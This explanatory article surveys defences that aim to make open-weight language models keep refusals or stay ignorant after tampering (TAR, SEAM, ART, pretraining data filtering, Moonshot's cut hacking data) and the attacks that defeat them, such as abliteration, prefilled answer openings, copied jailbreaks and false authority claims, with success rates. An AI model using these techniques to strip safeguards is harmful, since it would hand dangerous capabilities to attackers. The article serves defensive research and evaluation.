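Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model doesn't have to get their training data past a provider. Ordinary refusals won't delay them for long either, since Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can remove them. Researchers have since tried to train refusals that are harder to remove. Two prominent methods are TAR, which simulates malicious fine-tuning during training so that the model stays safe after a real attack, and SEAM, which trains the model so that malicious fine-tuning ruins it.

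### How TAR trains against tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who has the weights and limited compute, enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning, for example. Someone with a large part of the compute used for the original training could train a model without safeguards instead. They left jailbreaks out of their threat model.

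The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, then runs a loop. In each round, the training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It measures how harmful the copy has become and calculates which weight changes would make the copy less harmful. It then applies those changes to the original weights, along with others that preserve the model's ordinary skills, and discards the copy.

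Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original model and the simulated attack raises it to 0.62. If a slightly lower value would make the attacked copy less harmful, TAR lowers the original weight, for example to 0.499. This shortcut treats the attack as a fixed shift of 0.12, because tracing how a change to the starting weight would carry through all 64 attack steps may not be feasible.

The objective is

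$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(A(\theta);\,D_{\mathrm{TR}})\big]\;+\;\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\;L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta;\,D_{\mathrm{retain}})$$

θ is the model's weights. A is an attack drawn from 𝒜_train, the set of attacks that the developer simulates, and A(θ) is the weights after that attack. L_TR measures how harmful the attacked model is on a set of examples, D_TR, and 𝔼 averages the result over the attacks. L_retain measures how much ordinary skill the model has lost, using harmless text, D_retain. It checks how well the model still predicts that text, and how far its internal activations have moved from where they were before the loop began. The two λs set the balance between resisting attacks and staying useful.

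This objective resembles the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, but the attacker changes the model's weights instead of an input image, and the developer averages over sampled attacks instead of searching for the worst one. The attacker's assumed capability depends entirely on 𝒜_train, the set of training attacks, which Tamirisa and colleagues filled with fine-tuning attacks.

The choice of L_TR also made a big difference. When the model was trained to make the attacker's fine-tuning go badly, it learned to disrupt the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Rewarding the attacked model for being unsure of every next word eventually produced resistance that lasted through the whole simulated attack. For refusals, the training instead rewarded the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

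Tamirisa and colleagues got TAR's best results when they tried to stop Llama-3-8B-Instruct from using expert knowledge that could help with weapons or hacking. The unprotected model answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. An earlier method, RMU, lowered the score to 31.2%, but 26 fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 64.9% on average. With TAR, the score was 28.1% before the same attacks and 35.2% after them. TAR also lowered accuracy in other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity experiments.

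TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded on average 72.5% of the time against the ordinary Llama model and 63.9% against the TAR version (the paper also gives this figure as 61.7%). TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The paper's claim that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning" fits the knowledge experiments much better than the refusal ones. Even in the knowledge experiments, TAR was less reliable when the attacker used some learning rates unlike those in training, or trained only a small set of added weights.

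### How SEAM makes fine-tuning backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) argues that defences such as TAR make malicious fine-tuning harder but leave the model trainable on harmful data. Each training step still moves the model closer to being harmful, so an attacker with more data or a higher learning rate can succeed. The paper's own defence, SEAM, tries to make each step also damage the model's ordinary skills.

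The developer computes two gradients. The first, g_a, comes from harmful questions with harmful answers. An attacker's fine-tuning would move the weights against g_a to reduce the loss on those answers. The second, g_b, comes from harmless questions and answers. SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions, as measured by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

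If the attacker takes a small training step of size η, the loss on harmless examples, L_b, changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\,\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|\,\cos(g_a,g_b)$$

where ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient. A negative cosine makes the change positive, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks. For example, if both gradients have length 1, the cosine is −0.5 and η is 0.01, each step lowers the loss on harmful answers by about 0.01 and raises the loss on harmless ones by about 0.005.

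The full loss that SEAM minimises has three parts:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{ul}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{up}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{sd}}$$

L_sd is the cosine similarity. L_ul pushes the model away from harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and without it the model's general performance fell almost to chance. The coefficients α and β set the balance between the three terms. Calculating exactly how each weight affects the direction of the gradients would take too much computation on a large model, so SEAM moves the weights slightly, recomputes the gradients and estimates the effect from the difference.

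Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the weights, trains on harmful questions and answers, and chooses the training settings, including the learning rate. They claimed that their defense, SEAM, defeats this attacker because a gentle attack leaves the refusals in place and a strong one ruins the model. In one test on Llama 2 7B, the attack used kinds of harm that SEAM's training had not covered. Training at a moderate learning rate raised the unprotected model's harmfulness score from 5% to 78.5%, but the SEAM version scored 1.5% and kept most of its general ability. At the highest rate, the SEAM version's harmfulness score was zero, but its average on general tests had fallen from 50.9% to 26.6%.

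Honest users could still fine-tune the model. After training to judge whether film reviews were positive, the SEAM version scored 94.4% and the unprotected one 94.0%. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might find a way to train the model for a particular harmful task while preserving its other skills, and that they had not tested SEAM on very large models.

An attacker who ruins a copy loses little, because they can start again from the original download. SEAM helps only if every attempt fails to produce a model that is both harmful and useful.

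### Removing refusals without fine-tuning

Simple variations on fine-tuning had defeated TAR and SEAM in earlier re-tests. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether an attacker needs to fine-tune at all. A language model picks up a lot of harmful knowledge in its original training, so an attacker may only need to get past its refusals. Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of TAR and SEAM and attacked them with abliteration and prefilling, neither of which involves computing gradients.

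Arditi and colleagues found that a model's refusals depend heavily on one direction in its activations, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Abliteration builds on this finding, and Kuo and colleagues applied it by editing the weights to remove that direction. For prefilling, they started the model's answer to every request with the same general phrase of agreement.

They used three standard collections of harmful requests, and a second language model judged whether each answer was harmful. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

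| Requests | Protection | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Ordinary refusals | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| BeaverTails | Ordinary refusals | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| HarmBench | Ordinary refusals | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
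| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration on AdvBench and HarmBench. Its trap damages a model when the weights move step by step against g_a, and abliteration doesn't change the weights that way. When Kuo and colleagues abliterated the SEAM model once, it lost its refusals, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

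TAR held up better, especially on BeaverTails. But the TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the model with ordinary refusals, so it may have given fewer harmful answers partly because it gave fewer good answers of any kind. It also complied with 29% of the HarmBench requests without any attack, about four times as many as the ordinary model.

The original versions of TAR and SEAM might have done somewhat better. Kuo and colleagues simulated only 4 to 16 steps of fine-tuning instead of the developers' 64 when they trained TAR, and they trained SEAM on different data. For TAR, they also tested only refusals, so we can't tell from their results whether abliteration would recover the expert knowledge that TAR suppressed in its developers' most successful experiments.

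### How many tries the attacker gets

To get the abliteration figures, Kuo and colleagues made 96 altered versions of each 8B model, varying which layer they changed and by how much, and counted a request as a success if any version answered it harmfully. The figures therefore overstate how often a single altered model would answer harmfully. Against SEAM, one version picked at random succeeded on only 4% of AdvBench requests.

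An attacker doesn't have to pick a version at random, though. Kuo and colleagues chose the version that worked best on a separate set of requests, and it succeeded on 84% of AdvBench. The best ten together reached 96%. On HarmBench, the single version chosen this way succeeded on only 8%, but five together reached 90%. Someone who shares an altered copy needs to do this search only once.

Against TAR, the best single version succeeded on 30% of AdvBench requests and the best ten on 52%. In one place, the paper reports that the full search succeeded on 62% of AdvBench requests and 33% of HarmBench requests. In another, it reports 68% and 77%. TAR's resistance on HarmBench is therefore quite uncertain.

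Combining abliteration with prefilled text made the biggest difference on smaller models. On BeaverTails, abliteration alone succeeded 41% of the time against a SEAM model with 3 billion weights, and the combination succeeded 80% of the time.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports similar weaknesses in three other models: a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard; SafeLM, which had received safety training from pretraining onwards; and Qwen3.5-9B. One attack combined malicious standing instructions with prefilling, and another removed the model's internal representation of refusal. Harmful answers rose substantially, even though the attacks involved no training. The study recommends that developers test prompts, internal representations and weights before releasing a model.

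### How far prefilling can go

When Kuo and colleagues used prefilling alone, with one generic phrase, it added at most 9 percentage points in the table. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested prefilling much more extensively, with 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models.

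A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the request and the answer so far. Safety training often makes a refusal very likely at the start of the answer, but a refusal is much less likely after a first sentence that agrees to help. The training teaches the right response mainly at the start of the answer, which an attacker can skip by writing the first sentence for the model.

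Struppek and colleagues looked most closely at six large recent models, of which Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant. On the other five, the most effective kind of opening, tried in five versions per request, succeeded on between 74% and more than 90% of requests. When the attacker could try all 23 kinds, the rate was close to 100% for nearly every model and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The researchers counted an answer as a success only if two separate judges rated it strongly helpful, which excluded answers that began by complying but gave nothing useful. With the same number of tries but no prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests, but most of the others resisted much better, so repetition doesn't explain most of the effect. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

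In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, reported testing an open-weight model that its Chinese maker, Moonshot, said rivalled the top American models at coding. Kimi complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the testers started each of its answers with the same short text, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. This worked for every kind of threat they tested, although Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

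Those percentages don't show whether the testers used an API, a downloaded copy or both. The difference matters because Moonshot can block prefilling in its own API but not on downloaded copies.

FAR.AI tested an earlier open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, entirely through DeepSeek's official API. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that it refused every direct request, then failed against three simple attacks:

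| Attack | What the attacker has to control | Time the testers spent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak copied from social media | The prompt | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| A false claim of special authority | The prompt and the standing instructions | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilling | Both of those and the opening of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Prefilling took the most work of the three. The jailbreak took the least because someone had already written it for DeepSeek's previous model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and coding. An attacker who could only type prompts would have had as much success as one who could prefill the model's answers, and neither would have needed the weights.

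### The price of the cheapest attack

TAR and SEAM are designed to protect a model against fine-tuning, the most powerful attack available to most people who hold its weights. Fine-tuning can remove refusals and also teach new skills, as it has for image models fine-tuned to depict real people. But a model that resists some fine-tuning won't necessarily resist weaker attacks. TAR's training covers only a sample of fine-tuning runs, and SEAM's trap depends on the attacker following a particular gradient. Prefilling doesn't change the weights, so there is no reason to expect either method to stop it.

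An attacker will usually choose the cheapest attack that works. Suppose that removing a model's refusals costs $200 by fine-tuning and $10 by abliteration, while prefilling costs nothing beyond running the model. A defence that raises the cost of fine-tuning to $20,000 makes no difference to an attacker who can succeed by prefilling. If the developer blocks prefilling, the attacker can still abliterate the model for $10. The higher cost of fine-tuning matters only when both cheaper attacks fail, or when the attacker wants a skill that the model doesn't have.

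Tamirisa and colleagues said they left jailbreaks out, and they suggested that future work defend against both jailbreaks and tampering. Abliteration is harder to exclude because it changes the weights, which makes it tampering by their definition. People also use it in practice, and "abliterated" is one of the tags on the thousands of altered models that Stokel-Walker found on Hugging Face. These tags are visible on the site to anyone choosing attacks for 𝒜_train in 2026.

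Kuo and colleagues tried adding abliteration to the training. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), works much like TAR's loop. Each round abliterates the model at the layer where this makes harmful answers most likely. It then computes weight changes that would make the altered model worse at producing those answers and applies them to the original weights. A developer can use ART alone or with another defence.

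On a small Gemma model, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM cut the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR cut the rate from 76% to 55%. Used alone, ART also raised the model's refusals of harmless requests from none to 11%.

A separate experiment on the 8B Llama model compared abliteration with fine-tuning. ART alone lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without ART. With ART and TAR combined, fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. These attacks were stronger than those in the earlier experiment, so the 67% doesn't mean that ART made TAR worse.

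These results suggest that a developer has to train against each kind of attack separately, and that even then the protection is partial. SEAM hardly affected abliteration, and ART didn't affect fine-tuning. An attacker needs only one attack that the developer missed or didn't fully defeat. The developer could keep adding attacks to the training loop, including jailbreaks and many kinds of prefilled opening, but each addition takes computing time and may make the model less useful.

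Kuo and colleagues think the underlying problem is that these defences suppress harmful answers but leave the knowledge behind them in the weights. Their experiments are consistent with this, since abliteration adds no knowledge to the model but still gets it to answer. If they are right, better refusals can make that knowledge harder to extract, but an attacker with the weights and enough patience will still be able to extract it.

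## Is it better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights?

A developer could try to release a model that never learned the dangerous knowledge, instead of training one to refuse. An attacker could still remove the model's refusals, but it would have little knowledge of, say, how to make a virus more dangerous.

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text. A developer can remove dangerous documents before this stage, which is called data filtering, or later train the finished model to lose what it learned from them, which is called unlearning. Unlearning is easier to try because it doesn't require training a new model from scratch, but the knowledge often comes back.

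### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

RMU, the unlearning method that Tamirisa and colleagues compared with TAR, trains a model to produce nearly random activations on text about a dangerous subject, while keeping its activations on other text much the same. The model then does badly on questions about the subject, but the weights that stored the facts may hardly have changed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities. A little more training can remove the wrapper.

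In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues took a model that had learned about biological threats and applied circuit breaking, which also scrambles the activations for a chosen subject. They then fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to that subject, and the protection quickly failed. The articles couldn't have taught the model the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. A model trained on filtered data got no better at the same questions after this fine-tuning.

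Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how fast the knowledge returns when the attacker does have relevant text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each protected model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could. A model trained on data with individual medical words and phrases removed needed 13 times as much text to catch up as the largest RMU model. A model trained without whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much, so the advantage of filtering depends a lot on how it is done.

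### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that knew little about biological threats but was otherwise normal. They started with 24,453 documents on the subject and had a language model list the key terms. A simple program searched the training text for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of them to need further checking and stayed in. The rest could go to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which judged whether a text was about the subject or merely shared some of its vocabulary. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

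The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the term search caught. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed about half as much there.

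The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore kept 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. A second version used 1,076 WMDP-Bio questions, hid the options and measured the probability the model gave each answer on its own. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. With the options shown, they did worse than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking lowered the score further. Tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology showed no noticeable loss.

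O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attacker with access to the weights by fine-tuning the models on the threat documents for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, which the researchers described as a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. TAR's developers, by comparison, had assumed an attacker with enough computing power for about 500 steps.

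One limit of the test is that the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard version of WMDP-Bio. Its knowledge was below expert level even without filtering, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading model.

The clearest weakness of the filtered models was that they could still use facts they had not learned if the prompt supplied them. The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no defence the researchers tried worked when they fine-tuned the model before supplying the abstract.

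They also tried teaching the model falsehoods about biological threats, reasoning that wrong beliefs might be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge are to fill. It didn't help, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 of computing.

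That condition matters more than the price of computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest that collecting good training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Filtering would then stop a novice who can run a fine-tuning program but can't tell a sound laboratory protocol from a useless one. An expert probably needs the model less. But as with abliterated models, one capable person could fine-tune the model and share it with novices.

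Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments show that leaving data out of training can be undone cheaply when the data is easy to get. They trained protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences and which biologists use for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The models had up to 3 billion weights. Excluding viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins, but they stayed about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing sequences cost $47 to $79 and restored its ability to predict viral proteins. Most of those sequences are public, so an attacker would have little trouble finding them.

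Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make relearning harder. They filtered medical documents out of the training text, then used some of those documents against the model. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more likely. Once every 50 steps, their program did the reverse with medical text, moving the weights to make it less likely. They counted how much medical text each model then needed, in fine-tuning, to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about 1 billion weights:

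| Protection | Medical text needed to catch up | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1× |
| Filtering whole documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5× |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2× |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens | 20× |

Suppression had almost no effect on general text, though it did some damage in biology, the nearest subject that the researchers wanted to keep. A twentyfold increase is a large improvement on the other methods, but 2 million tokens is still only about a ten-thousandth of the text originally used to train the model.

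The first row's 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, can't be compared directly with the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted in *Deep Ignorance*, because the experiments measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning how they are written, which wouldn't help it much with questions about facts. O'Brien and colleagues' models were also nearly seven times as large and had been trained on far more text. A developer can't tell from either number how long a filter on a leading model would last.

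### Does filtering get stronger in larger models?

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models seems to grow with size. When Rathi and Radford filtered individual medical tokens out of the training data, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the factor was about 30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, and its answers to everyday health questions were mostly wrong or incoherent. Maiwald and colleagues also found that filtering impaired larger protein models more than smaller ones.

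It is less clear whether larger models are harder to retrain. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, the largest model needed several times as much computing to recover as the next largest, and a larger share of its original training. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share. For the document filter in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of text needed fell only slightly, from 0.13 million tokens in the smallest model to 0.10 million in the largest. Larger models use more computing per token, so the total computing can rise even when the amount of text doesn't.

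All these models are small. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models.

### Moonshot's hacking data

Moonshot gives a rare account of a developer removing data from a leading model's training before publishing its weights. The launch post on its Kimi site describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training went on. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in an intermediate stage of training and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both and kept general programming.

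Moonshot then compared the release with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to get code of its choice to run. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% and that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, had solved 85.7%.

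The cuts had a much smaller effect than the rest of the training. Without them, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from Kimi K3 to its successor. The cuts prevented 9.5 points of that rise, about a sixth. A model that gets much better at programming apparently also gets much better at exploiting programs, even when the developer leaves out the material on hacking.

Even the 9.5-point difference may be partly luck. The four scores exactly match 19, 17, 7 and 18 correct answers out of 21, so the test may have had only 21 tasks. If so, the two versions differed by two tasks, and another run could have closed the gap or widened it. The limit of three attempts also makes the released model look safer than it is, because someone running a downloaded copy can keep trying.

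The comparison can't show whether fine-tuning would restore the missing skill, because it only compares two finished models, but there is reason to expect that it would. Moonshot reported removing data from the later stages of training, not from pretraining, so whatever Kimi K3 learned about security in pretraining probably remains. An attacker could also easily find public write-ups of old software flaws to train on. Fine-tuning a model with nearly 3 trillion weights takes a lot of hardware, which would stop hobbyists but not a well-funded group.

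An attacker may not need to do this, because the released model still solves most of the tasks and FAR.AI's testers got past its refusals with a few lines of prefilled text. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was already quite capable. In a test by AISI and CAISI, published by NIST, it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

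Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), and it argues that open models help organisations check their own software. It defends the release on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, rather than claiming the release is harmless. By Moonshot's own figures, an attacker could already download a DeepSeek model that is slightly better at hacking. The argument is reasonable, but it would less easily justify releasing the model without the cuts to its hacking ability, and an attacker might undo those cuts. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

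### Which knowledge can a filter keep out?

Filtering works best on knowledge that is precise and appears in few documents. A model trained without the relevant papers can't easily infer how a particular virus changed when it spread through the air between mammals. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such facts with tendencies like rudeness or willingness to obey a harmful request. A model can learn these tendencies from almost any text, and in experiments, filtering out toxic writing has sometimes made models easier to attack.

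Filtering has to remove more than the dangerous facts themselves. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science or engineering gives lasting protection but removing a niche topic does not, perhaps because a model can work out some of what is missing from related material. Results also depend on how the developer filters. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss found one form of filtering ineffective. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), filtering is among the most durable defences, but researchers still don't know which training content produces which abilities.

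Filtering is poorly suited to hacking. Programmers need to know how memory errors happen in order to avoid them, and security teams need to know how attackers exploit them. A filter broad enough to remove hacking skill would also remove much of what makes the model useful for programming. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones, and Moonshot's result gives little reason to expect that it can.

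Agents with web search also weaken filtering, because they can fetch dangerous text that is online, and *Deep Ignorance* showed that a filtered model can use what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the attacker could have found the same page without a model. That is true of a single fact, but an agent that reads and combines a hundred papers may save a novice months of work. Filtering therefore protects best against an attacker who lacks both the knowledge and the documents that contain it.

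### Should a hosted model be ignorant too?

A developer who wants some protection to remain after an open-weight model is downloaded has few alternatives to filtering the training data. The provider of an API-served model has more options and gives up more by filtering. A provider that leaves the knowledge in the weights can offer it to vetted customers, such as vaccine researchers who may need exactly the virology a filter would remove, and use external safeguards to keep it from everyone else. Anthropic does something similar with hacking, giving selected defenders a version of Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

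The two approaches require similarly little extra computing, but they differ in how easily a mistake can be corrected. Filtering the training data took O'Brien and colleagues less than 1% of their training compute, and Anthropic estimates that its newer classifiers add about 1% to the computing needed to run the model. If an external filter blocks too many honest biologists, the provider can loosen it the same week. A developer who learns after pretraining that its data filter removed too much or too little may have to train the model again.

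Filtering the training data can still make sense for a hosted model. Attackers have bypassed external safeguards before, and those safeguards don't protect stolen weights. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, but this weakness matters less on a provider's servers, where a dangerous paper pasted into the prompt has to pass the provider's filters, than on a downloaded copy, where nobody checks the input.

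O'Brien and colleagues suggest making use of that weakness. A provider could train its model on filtered data, keep the sensitive documents in a separate database, and give the model access to them only when it is serving a trusted customer. Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which the developer steers dangerous knowledge into a small, known part of the weights during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep the complete model for vetted users. Either way, a provider could give researchers the knowledge they need, and a developer could publish a version of the model without it.

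## When does a claim of robustness give false assurance?

A developer who trains a model to resist attack usually publishes a figure for how well the training worked. The figure may be wrong even for the attacker it describes, as it was for SABRE, an image defence that Carlini broke by correcting one line of code. Or it may be right for that attacker, but readers assume it covers others too. Someone who reads that a model withstands fine-tuning may conclude that its weights are safe to publish, although nobody has tried abliteration on it.

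An accurate robustness figure can still give false assurance if people read it too broadly. Better testing can catch inaccurate figures, but preventing this misreading requires a plain description of the attacker tested. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, because people who run their own copy of a model can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

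### Defences that only confused the attack

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient. A defence that leaves the attacker without a useful gradient can therefore look strong, even if many small changes to an image would still fool the model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect, which they named obfuscated gradients. Under the threat model each developer had chosen, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, so the claims of robustness were false for the attackers the developers had named.

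One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.65 and 0.66 both become 1111110000. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show an attacker how to alter the picture. The developers had written an attack to get around this, and their classifier still labelled 50% of the altered pictures correctly. Athalye and his co-authors ran each picture through the real encoding but computed the gradient from a smooth approximation of it. Accuracy fell to zero with the same limit on the size of the changes.

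The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50%. Adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust, because the developers had trained the classifier against the weaker attack.

Other defences relied on randomness. One resized and padded every picture at random, and its developers thought that an attack covering many more of the possible versions would be computationally impossible. But an attack that averaged the gradient over random versions reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

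Readers can sometimes spot the problem in the published results. An attacker who can change a picture without limit should always succeed, since they can turn it plain grey. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and an attacker who has the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. SABRE's results broke the first rule, with about 93% accuracy under changes large enough to turn any picture grey. On speech recordings, the model's accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.4% with one. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it a checklist and a screenshot of the paper.

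A leading security conference had nevertheless accepted the paper in 2024, six years after Athalye and his co-authors published their warning. SABRE's developers then revised their code three times, and Carlini broke each new version by changing one more line. Their paper described the defence as robust against adaptive attacks, although they had never tested it against one.

### Re-running the attacks on tamper-resistant models

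Tamper resistance has had similar problems. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested two defences using models that the defences' developers had published. The first, TAR, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, and they tested the version meant to suppress knowledge useful for biological weapons. The second, RepNoise, trains a model to turn its activations on harmful questions and answers into noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

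The testers mostly kept to the kinds of attack that the developers claimed to resist, and made small changes to the tests.

| What the testers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The program's random choices, which varied over five runs of each attack | All three of the TAR attacks they repeated brought accuracy on the biology questions above 60% at least once. The developers had reported about 45% for one and no success for the others |
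| The training program, for which they used a popular public one | Attacks on both defences worked more consistently |
| How gradually the attack's learning rate rose and fell | The attack on TAR succeeded every time |
| The format of the test questions | An earlier TAR model scored above 45% without any attack, when it had seemed to be guessing at 25% |
| The training data, which they replaced with harmless text | The TAR model recovered much of its biology, and the RepNoise model largely went back to answering harmful questions after 100 examples |

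The original RepNoise tests used the same order of training examples every time, so repeating a test gave the same result. An attacker can shuffle the examples and try again. If an attack works one time in five, someone who runs it ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Whether RepNoise withstands an attack can depend on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. An appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that, at one learning rate, the defence survived three passes through the harmful data with one seed but failed after a single pass with another. The developers left averages over seeds out of the main paper because the results varied so much, and acknowledged this as a limitation. An MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, also found that the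 same attack could succeed from one starting point and fail from another.

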